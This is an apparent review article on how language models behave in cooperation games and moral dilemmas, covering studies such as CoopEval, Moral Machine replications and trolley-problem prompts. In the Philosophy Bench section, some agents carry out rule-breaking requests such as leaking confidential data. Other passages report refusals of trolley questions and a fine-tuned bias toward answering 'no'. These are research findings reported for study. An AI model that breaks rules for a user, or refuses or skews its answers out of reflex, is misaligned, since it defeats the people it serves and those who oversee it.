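*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found very different results when it tested six models in one-shot games: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) and the small Qwen3-30B nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time, though it contributed only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. The average payoff was 0.07 on a scale where universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1. GPT-4o scored −0.13 because it cooperated with players that defected.

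Two of these models also appear in Affonso's study, so the choice of models can't explain the whole difference.

| | Affonso | *CoopEval* baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Usually ten, with a known end | One |
| Instruction | Choose an option | Maximise your own points |
| Both cooperate / both defect | 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Lone defector / lone cooperator | 5 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperates | 69% | Almost never |
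| Gemini 3 Flash cooperates | 57% | Almost never |

Repetition makes the biggest difference. Tewolde and colleagues also had the six models play repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one and the same instruction to maximise their own points. The average payoff rose from 0.07 to 0.59.

The last round of Affonso's games provides a second test, because a player who only wants points has no reason to cooperate when nobody can punish or reward it later. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54% in round nine to 0% in round ten, and GPT-4.1's fell from 47% to 1.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated 32% of the time in the last round, and three other Claude models did so 56–59% of the time. Affonso suggests that these Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not reason backwards from the final round. Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in *CoopEval*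 is evidence against the first explanation, at least when a prompt tells the model to maximise its own points.

Payoffs are an unlikely cause. Suppose two players cooperate until one of them defects, after which both defect for good, and that another round always follows with probability δ. Let R be the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and T what a lone defector gets. Cooperating for good is worth R/(1 − δ), and defecting now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

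δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

This threshold is one half for both sets of payoffs in the table. For Affonso's other three versions of the prisoner's dilemma, it is between one half and two-thirds. Affonso's games have a fixed end, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but their payoffs make cooperation no easier than *CoopEval*'s do.

GPT-4o's choices also depend on wording. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with *CoopEval*'s payoffs multiplied by 100, but the prompt set no goal and described cooperating as giving points to a partner. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials. It also contributed in 96 of 100 trials of a public goods game where, as in *CoopEval*, each point contributed returned half a point to every player. The goal is not the only possible reason for the gap with *CoopEval*, because Tewolde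 and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to reason before choosing, which alone can sharply reduce its cooperation.

### Styles in repeated play

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, an early benchmark for repeated games, Akata and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 did well in games that rewarded self-interest and badly when it had to coordinate by taking turns. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once.

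Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, looked for such styles by entering models in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments. In most of them, two copies each of an OpenAI model and a Google model played against ten classic strategies, such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After each phase, strategies that scored above average gained copies and weak ones lost them. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models knew this chance. They were prompted to maximise their total score.

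The table gives cooperation rates in the five tournaments with the newer models. Claude 3 Haiku took part only in the last one, where the models mainly played each other.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | |
| 10%, with a random player added in each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% | |
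| 10%, mostly language models | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

The payoffs were the same as in Affonso's main version, so the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half. Gemini's cooperation collapsed when that chance fell to 25%, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before and died out after two phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros sampled the models' written explanations from this tournament. Gemini mentioned how soon the match might end in 146 of its 148 explanations, and GPT-4o mini did so in three of its ten.

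The models also differed in how often they cooperated right after a round in which they had cooperated and the other player had defected. In the tournament with three language models, Claude cooperated 63% of the time after such a round, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%.

Payne and Alloui-Cros call these patterns strategic fingerprints. They ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as strategies multiplied or died out, so small differences between conditions are unreliable. GPT-4o mini made only 194 decisions before dying out in the 75% tournament. But the OpenAI model cooperated more than the Google model in all seven tournaments, and Gemini's drop to 2.2% is far too large to be sampling error.

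### What reasoning changes

Li and Shirado compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four developers. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in one-shot games with no stated goal.

| | Prisoner's dilemma, without → with reasoning | Public goods game, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o → o1) | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking) | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
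| DeepSeek (V3 → R1) | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on) | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell with reasoning in every row, but the developers' models didn't become more alike. All the models except DeepSeek's tended to cooperate without reasoning, and all except Anthropic's tended to defect with it. The drop was smallest for Anthropic, whose row is the only one that compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The other rows compare different models, whose training may have differed in many ways besides reasoning.

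Li and Shirado also varied how much GPT-4o reasoned by making it write out a set number of steps before choosing. Its contribution rate in the public goods game fell from 96% with one step to 33% with fifteen. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut the rate by 58%. In one trial, its last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", a goal that wasn't in the prompt. The extra steps may reduce cooperation by leading the model to treat the question as a test of game theory.

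When GPT-4o and o1 played repeatedly in mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more, so the gap between them narrowed. In groups with two of each, contributions settled below 50%. Each o1 player earned more than the GPT-4o players in its own group, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a 15-round public goods game played by seven agents running on the same model. In each round, agents chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other and a group whose members could not. Older models without built-in reasoning contributed an average of 13.7 to 18.7 of their 20 tokens, while OpenAI's reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6.

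However, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, averaging 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Despite the higher contributions, agents at high effort earned about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone, partly because they punished each other more. The average contribution at high effort varied widely, so the upward trend is uncertain.

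Reasoning has little effect on cooperation in newer models. In Affonso's repeated games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40% of the time without reasoning and 39% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 29% of the time without it and 27% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its ordinary one. In *CoopEval*'s one-shot games, models without reasoning defected as consistently as those with it. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which would make "non-reasoning" a misleading label. The large drop in cooperation that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and Li and Shirado found may be specific to the period when developers were adding reasoning to models that otherwise cooperated by default.

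### Alike on average, opposite at the end

Reasoning models look much more alike in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), where they played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. The experiment varied the opponent's reputation (good, bad or unknown), strategy and facial expression. A generous opponent always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating, while never earning less than the model. After each round, the model saw a picture of the opponent's face, which could show joy, regret or anger.

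Among three older models, average cooperation ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5. Among three reasoning models it ranged only from 52% for Gemini 3 Flash to 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.2 in between. The older models cooperated more when the opponent's expressions were friendly. The reasoning models' predictions changed with the expressions, but on average their choices didn't.

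The similar averages partly result from the study's design. The reasoning models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous opponents and 18% with extortionate ones, and each type appeared in half of the games. The models all reciprocate strongly, and any model that does so will average about 50% under this design. The researchers also asked the reasoning models to explain every decision, but not the older ones in the main runs, and that may have changed their behaviour.

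The models' choices were no longer similar in the last round. With generous opponents, Claude cooperated in that round in all 90 games and GPT-5.2 in none, although their average cooperation rates over 20 rounds were almost the same. Gemini cooperated in 55 of the 90 games. It usually cooperated if the opponent had a good reputation (26 of 30 games) but did so in only 9 of 30 games if the opponent had a bad one.

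de Melo and colleagues also used a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were copying a hostile opponent. The three reasoning models cooperated every time. Models from different developers agree most when the game and the stated goal leave one best action, as here and in *CoopEval*'s one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A repeated game can reward several strategies, and the models settle on different ones.

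That agreement also depends on the models' ability. None of the six open-weight models that de Melo and colleagues tested always cooperated in the harmony game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Meta's Llama 4 barely distinguished generous opponents from extortionate ones.

### Does a model have a stable character?

Affonso describes the differences between models as "strategic personalities". A model with such a personality should behave similarly when another researcher writes the prompt and chooses the opponents. The table compares four of the models that both Affonso and another team tested in repeated games.

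| Model | Affonso | Another study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 87–96% (Payne and Alloui-Cros) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 2–93% (Payne and Alloui-Cros) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 57% (de Melo and colleagues) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 52% (de Melo and colleagues) |

The cooperation rates of the first two models clearly don't carry over from one study to the other. GPT-4o mini cooperated at least 37 percentage points more often in the tournaments than in Affonso's games. That gap was larger than the gap between GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in either study, except when matches were likely to end at once. The order of the models was more stable, with GPT-4o mini cooperating more than Gemini 2.5 Flash in both studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also cooperated more than Gemini 3 Flash in both, though by only four points in the second.

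Response rules are more likely to be stable traits than average cooperation rates because they account for what the opponent does, but they can change too. Right after being exploited, GPT-4o mini cooperated about 16% of the time in the ordinary 10% tournament and 47% of the time when most of its opponents were language models. Affonso classes the Gemini 3 family as models that build trust and then always defect in the last round, but in de Melo and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in most of its last rounds with generous opponents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to keep cooperating to the end in both studies, though no one has yet tested it in the same games with an instruction to maximise its own points.

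Affonso also gave models from different developers the same label. The models that mostly returned cooperation and seldom forgave defection included several from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both stopped cooperating in the last round. Llama 3.3 70B fitted no known strategy, since it cooperated more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%).

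Differences between versions of a developer's models are as large as any between developers. Affonso reports that OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50% to 1.5% over several generations, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which is in a smaller size class. The next table shows each product line separately, and all models within a line were tested with the same experimental design.

| Product line | Versions | Cooperation rate |
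|---|---|---|
| GPT, full size | 4.1 → 5.3 → 5.4 | 54% → 23% → 48% |
| GPT Mini | 4o → 4.1 → 5 | 50% → 39% → 6% |
| GPT Nano | 4.1 → 5 | 15% → 2% |
| Gemini Flash | 2.0 → 2.5 → 3 | 8% → 29% → 57% |
| Gemini Pro | 3 → 3.1 | 56% → 36% |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5 → 4.6 | 69% → 71% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.6 | 70% → 72% |

Across successive versions, OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative and Google's Flash models much more so, while cooperation in OpenAI's full-size models fell and then recovered. Only the Claude lines stayed steady, and each had just one small update. The rates for the larger models each come from fewer than a hundred games, but cooperation fell by about 20 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. That drop is larger than the gap of about six points between the average OpenAI model and the average Google model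 in the study.

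## Agreement on moral dilemmas among models and with people

When a prompt tells a model to maximise its points, a social dilemma often has a best answer that the model can calculate. Most moral dilemmas have no such answer, and researchers who report "agreement" on them may mean that models match each other, that models match people, or that they have similar reasons. Two models can give the same verdict when most people would give the opposite one, and a model can side with most people for reasons that few of them would accept. Most experiments test only one of these kinds of agreement.

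### Clear cases and ambiguous ones

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models short scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 of the scenarios, one action was clearly better, such as waiting for a pedestrian instead of running her over. In the other 680, there were reasons against both actions, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life. The researchers asked about every scenario in six ways (three styles of question, each with the actions in both orders) and averaged the answers.

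In the clear cases, most models chose the better action. Some exceptions involved games and sport. At least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred to deal themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck, and at least seven preferred to take a shortcut in a marathon. The smallest models wavered even when the choice was easy, and some changed their answers when the form of the question changed.

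Most models were undecided in the ambiguous cases, but seven had clear preferences, favoring one action by about 80 to 20 on average. The researchers compared models by correlating their probabilities of choosing the first action. Like chance-corrected agreement, this correlation is high only if two models' preferences vary together across scenarios. Four models from three companies (GPT-4, two early Claude models and Google's PaLM 2) had correlations of at least 0.75 with each other. Their correlations with models in a second, mostly open-source cluster were at most 0.28. All four refused to help the mother die and chose to continue a revolution against an oppressive regime even though people would be killed.

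The researchers suspected that preference tuning had given the four models similar views, but they didn't test this. They also compared only models that answered consistently and confidently, which probably made agreement look higher than it was among all 28. Human annotators judged which action was better only in the clear cases, so the survey results don't establish whether most people would agree with the four models about the mother's request.

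### Distance from people in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto (2024) turned the Moral Machine scenarios into text and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*. The scenarios varied nine attributes, including the number of people at risk, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing on a red light.

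For each attribute, Takemoto calculated how much more often a model spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over everything else. A model that spares women 55% of the time and men 45% of the time scores 0.1 for sex. The distance between a model and people is

D = √Σ (m(k) − h(k))²,

where m(k) and h(k) are the model's and people's scores on attribute k.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. The versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024 came closest to people. The table gives their approximate scores on six of the attributes.

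| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
| The larger group | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
| Law-abiding people | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Fit people over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |

These six gaps alone give a distance of about 0.78, in line with the 0.6–0.8 that bin Ahmad and Takemoto report for GPT-4 on all nine attributes. In five of the six rows, GPT-4 has the same preference as people but a stronger one. If people spare the humans in 80% of the scenarios that set humans against pets, two random people will agree about 68% of the time. Two copies of a model that spares the humans 95% of the time will agree about 90% of the time. So GPT-4 would usually give the majority's verdict, but copies of GPT-4 would agree with each other much more often than people do.

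A program that decided by tossing a coin would score zero on every attribute, which would put it about 1.1 or 1.2 away from people, judging by the rounded human scores. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and for open-source models with more than 10 billion parameters. For open-source models as a whole it was 1.2, so the typical one was no closer to people than the coin-tossing program. Claude 3 Opus was also at 1.2, partly because it preferred to spare unfit people and people of low status. Newer versions of a model weren't reliably closer to people. Claude Sonnet's distance fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, but that of Google's smallest Gemma model rose from 1.1 to 2.0 over two updates.

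Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations and found that the distance between models' judgments and people's shrank slowly as models got larger. The distance was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer to people. At that rate, a model would have to be about a thousand times larger to halve the distance. Size accounted for half of the variation, although Takemoto had to rely on outside estimates of the size of proprietary models. Reasoning also brought models, especially small ones, closer to people.

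The large models varied less than the small ones in how far their decisions were from people's. This doesn't establish that large models agree with each other, because two models can be equally far from people in opposite directions. Takemoto leaves open whether large models are converging on one set of values or just becoming more predictable.

### Labels that change the verdict

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found a flaw in the scenarios from 2024. The two options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and choosing Case 1 spared the larger group in about three-quarters of the relevant scenarios. It also usually spared pets, old people and men. When a scenario set passengers against pedestrians, choosing Case 1 always spared the same side.

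A model that always chose Case 1 would spare the larger group 75% of the time and the smaller group 25%, for a score of 0.5, which would look close to the human preference. A model that always chose Case 2 would seem to prefer smaller groups by 0.5 and humans over pets by 0.5. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's study of 52 models, two small Gemma 2 models scored about −0.4 on group size and 0.6 on humans over pets. That study followed the method of the 2024 study, so these apparent values may be mostly a tendency to choose Case 2.

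Oh and Demberg then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)". Almost all of Llama 2 7B's preferences reversed, because it now chose (B) whenever it gave a valid answer. When the researchers balanced the scenarios, some larger models, including GPT-4, still had fairly consistent preferences, but on many attributes these differed from the ones in the original study. Llama 3.1 70B was steadier than Llama 2, but it still changed about 11% of its answers when only the punctuation between parts of the prompt changed, 20% when letters replaced the case numbers, and 37% when the two case labels swapped places. Some answers would have changed even with the same prompt, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

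Small differences in distance from people are therefore not very reliable, especially for small models. The same problem affects comparisons between models. For example, bin Ahmad and Takemoto report that Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly favouring passengers to strongly favouring pedestrians after one update. If each side always had the same label in their scenarios too, a change in which label the model tends to choose could have produced that result.

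### Whether models share one moral outlook

Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a method from economics that infers preferences from repeated choices. It asked 39 models how acceptable it is to

- withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings,
- let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient,
- use personal data without consent for a large social benefit,
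- put a few people at risk to save many,
- restrict people's freedom for the general welfare.

In each of 161 rounds, a model had to answer all five questions at once, on a scale from 0 to 5, by choosing one of 100 listed combinations of answers. The list and its trade-offs changed between rounds. In some rounds, a model could agree more with one statement only by agreeing less with another.

If a model picks combination X when Y is also available, it prefers X to Y. It contradicts itself if its other choices imply the opposite. A decision-maker with one stable ranking of the combinations would make no such contradictions. Seror didn't require perfect consistency, because the short lists might leave out a model's favourite combination. A model passed if its choices were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choices from the same lists.

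Seven of the 39 models passed the consistency test. About two would have passed if all had chosen at random, so some of the consistency is probably real. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, so passing the test takes little sophistication.

Seror then mixed about 20 choices from each of the seven models and sorted the models into groups whose combined choices could have come from a single ranking. Across 500 such mixtures, pairs of models landed in the same group between 24% and 48% of the time, averaging 30%. Seror concludes that the models have a shared core with meaningful differences, but the evidence for a shared core is weak. The percentages would be easier to interpret if compared with how often two batches of one model's choices land in the same group. The models' estimated ideal answers were also close to the middle of the scale, between 2.2 and 3.06, which could reflect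 either similar moral views or a shared tendency to choose the middle.

Newer models differ from one another more clearly when they have to act. In *Philosophy Bench*, Brady and Mandel (2026) gave models acting as agents in simulated business software 100 everyday tasks in which the action with the best outcome breaks a rule. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to enrol a child in a cancer study. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided by majority which of several prepared descriptions matched the agent's actions. Each description counted as consequentialist (aiming at the best outcome), deontological (keeping to a duty or rule) or a compromise. Evasions and incompetent answers counted separately.

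According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would break a rule, while xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models and carried out requests that others refused. OpenAI's GPT-5 models relied on what the user wanted and mostly avoided moral language. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its behaviour the most when given a system prompt (a model's standing instructions) to follow either a rule-based or an outcome-based moral theory. Across all the models, instructions to respect rules had a stronger effect than instructions to pursue good outcomes.

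So two employers who use agents from different developers can get opposite decisions on the same request. These averages don't show how often any particular pair of models agrees, because two models could each comply with half of the requests but never the same ones. The benchmark also has no human sample, so it can't show whether Claude or Grok behaves more like an ordinary employee. Xu, Zhu and Yan found that models also differ over whom to favour. In 50,400 trials, all nine models were biased with respect to protected attributes, but the preferences varied with the type of model and the dilemma.

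### A lean towards inaction and towards "no"

Many dilemmas ask whether to do something, so answering "no" also means doing nothing. On these dilemmas, a model that tends to favor inaction and one that tends to say "no" will give the same answers. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) separated these two tendencies by rewording the question.

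Cheung and colleagues first compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. Where breaking a moral rule would bring a better outcome, people leaned towards doing nothing, and the models leaned that way more strongly. In a second study, with nearly 500 people, the researchers changed the wording so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 tended to answer "no" either way, but GPT-4o and people did not.

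404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model biased toward answering "no" gives that answer both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help, so its two answers give opposite advice.

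A habit of answering "no" distorts measured agreement much as a habit of choosing the first option does. Copies of a model that always says "no" agree every time if all users ask in the same words. But if each user picks at random between two wordings that give "no" opposite meanings, half of all pairs of users get opposite advice. A researcher who uses only one wording will mistake the copies' shared habit for a shared moral view.

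*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same lean towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing with the question. Turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question in English increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models were already a generation old, so newer ones may lean less towards "no".

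Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of both biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. Neither bias appeared in the version trained only to predict text or in Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. This is good evidence that chatbot fine-tuning produced the biases in Llama, because all three versions started from the same pretrained model and Centaur's fine-tuning didn't have this effect. The comparison doesn't isolate which part of the chatbot training was responsible, and other developers' models may have acquired the biases differently.

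A model that refuses to kill one person to save five may be following a rule against killing or may just prefer to do nothing, and it can be hard to tell which from its choice. *Philosophy Bench* has a similar ambiguity, because following the rule often means not doing what the user asked.

### One dilemma in two wordings

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. Earlier research cited in *A moral Turing test* found that people were less willing to push the person than to pull the lever.

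Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, meaning it more often sacrificed one person to save several. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four OpenAI models and varied the prompt. In the original prompt, the user said that the model knew the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" In a second version, the user asked whether pulling it was "morally permissible".

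With the original question, GPT-4o answered yes 14 times in 100, answered no 17 times, gave no clear answer 48 times, and refused 21 times. With the second question, it answered yes 99 times. The reasoning model o3-mini answered yes to both questions every time. The table shows the resulting agreement rates.

| | "Should I pull the lever?" | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3-mini, all responses | 14% | 99% |
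| GPT-4o and o3-mini, only yes and no | 45% | at least 99% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o, all responses | 32% | 98% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o, only yes and no | 50% | at least 98% |

A researcher who used only the first wording could conclude that the two models disagree about the trolley problem and that GPT-4o answers it inconsistently. With the second wording, the same models agree almost perfectly.

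The two questions aren't quite equivalent, because someone can think it permissible to pull the lever without thinking that anyone ought to. But GPT-4o also said yes 100 times out of 100 when Himmelreich described the scenario in full and still asked "Should I". Himmelreich's explanation is that asking for advice triggers a safety refusal, but this result shows that asking for advice can't be enough by itself.

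All four models said yes at least 94% of the time with these two revised prompts, so Himmelreich concludes that they share a utilitarian default on this dilemma. The evidence from GPT-4o mini is doubtful because the model still said yes when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

On the footbridge, the models did not converge. The table shows how often each said yes to pushing.

| | Original prompt | Scenario described | "Morally permissible" |
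|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 5% | 43% | 9% |

The reasoning models' low figures with the original prompt come largely from refusals, which made up 86% of o3-mini's responses and 55% of o3's. Like people, GPT-4o distinguishes between pulling the lever and pushing someone, but its choices were more extreme. When both scenarios were described in full, it always pulled the lever and never pushed.

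The tendency to pull the lever seems to conflict with the bias towards inaction that Cheung and colleagues found, since both studies tested GPT-4o. A likely reason is that the trolley problem is famous and its usual answer appears many times in the models' training data. If so, the trolley problem is a poor guide to how models will decide in an unfamiliar dilemma.

GPT-4o also said yes to the original trolley prompt less often over time, falling from 30% on 5 March 2026 to 14% nine days later, even though the prompt and model version were the same. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed a safety filter outside the model. Two people who ask the same model the same question in different weeks may therefore not be using identical systems.

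Researchers handle refusals in different ways. In the 2024 study, Takemoto dropped invalid answers, which removed a fifth of the responses from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Takemoto left out the 13-billion-parameter version because it hardly ever gave a valid answer. Scherrer and colleagues told models not to say that they couldn't answer moral questions. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same questions that people had answered, and asked again if a model declined to choose. Pressing for an answer is reasonable if the aim is to learn which way a model leans. But a user who asks for advice and gets a refusal has received no verdict, so a study of how models affect real decisions should count refusals as an outcome.

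### The same verdict for different reasons

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) studied the reasons models gave in 640 dilemmas based on the Moral Machine. In half of the dilemmas, the two groups at risk differed in size. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types, such as saving the most lives, protecting the vulnerable or treating all lives as equal. The researchers classed eight types as consequentialist and eight as deontological, then scored each model from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist).

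| Model | Saves the larger group | Balance of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning mode off | 95% | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 0.09 |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 0.18 |

These three models made nearly the same choice between a larger and a smaller group, but Qwen 3 appealed mostly to duties and QwQ mostly to outcomes. The comparison is rough because the measure of their reasons also includes dilemmas with groups of equal size. The two kinds of reasons also overlap, since protecting the vulnerable can be a duty or a way to reduce harm, as Samway and colleagues acknowledge.

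Models asked to reason before deciding chose to save the larger group 79% of the time on average, compared with 64% when they had to decide first and explain afterwards. Yet the reasons they gave after deciding focused more on outcomes, with the balance of reasons rising from 0.05 to 0.23. These reasons also predicted the models' choices less well than reasons given beforehand.

PaLM 2 gave an even clearer example in Takemoto's 2024 study. When asked why it had spared the less fit of two groups, it often answered that fewer people would die, even though the groups were the same size. It frequently gave the same reason after choosing to save the smaller group.

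## How closely models match human samples in games

In a typical public goods experiment, people contribute about half of their points in the first round, though some give everything and others nothing. Contributions then fall from round to round, but rise if the rules let players spend points to punish each other. A model can match people's average contribution and still get the spread, the decline or the reaction to punishment wrong. Whether it appears to behave like people therefore depends on which of these the researchers compared.

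### An early claim of likeness

The best-known early claim comes from a study published in 2024 by Mei and colleagues, who compared chatbots with players on MobLab, an online platform for economics experiments. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour was on average "statistically indistinguishable from a random human". Their test favours typical answers over varied ones, and GPT-4 wasn't typical in every game. It was more generous than people on average, and in the prisoner's dilemma it cooperated about twice as often.

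Other researchers found similar gaps. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies that compared models with people in strategic games. The models were usually fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to the equilibrium. Teo worked largely from abstracts, which seldom give the size of the gap, but one reports that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and people in 37%. Models can also cooperate less than people. Recent ones nearly always defect in that game when a prompt tells them to maximise their own points.

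In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the MobLab study, looked at the spread of choices. They gave GPT-4.1 the instructions for ten roles in games that 78,657 people had played on MobLab. When given no persona, the model generally made only one or two different choices in each role, while people's choices varied widely.

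### The first round and the last

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had groups of agents play five games with published human results. The twelve open-weight models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

In the public goods game, four copies of a model each received 20 points per round for ten rounds, and each player got back 0.4 points for every point anyone contributed. Before the first run, Bin Tareaf decided that a model would count as matching people if the 90% confidence interval for its average contribution lay within 10 percentage points of the human average. The table shows the average share contributed by people, by seven of the models, and by a simple program that bases its contribution on what the others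 gave.

| | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Simple program | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |

Eight of the eleven models with enough data were within the margin in the first round, and none were in the last. Contributions rose in seven models, stayed the same in three and fell in Qwen3 32B, which had started out contributing far less than people.

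The match in the first round is weaker evidence of likeness than it seems, because half is the obvious middle option and a program that always chose the middle would match people's average too. Qwen3 14B averaged exactly half in all 30 of its runs, whereas people average half because some give a lot and others give little.

Teo's second study, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), also found that models failed to match how people's contributions change over time. It tested 360 combinations of model size, temperature and other settings within the Qwen 2.5 family. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' rose slightly on average at every size.

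Yet the largest model's answers looked quite similar to people's when Teo asked how much it would contribute if the others gave a certain amount on average. For each extra token from the others, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, depending on the temperature. People who cooperate conditionally give 0.5 to 0.7 more.

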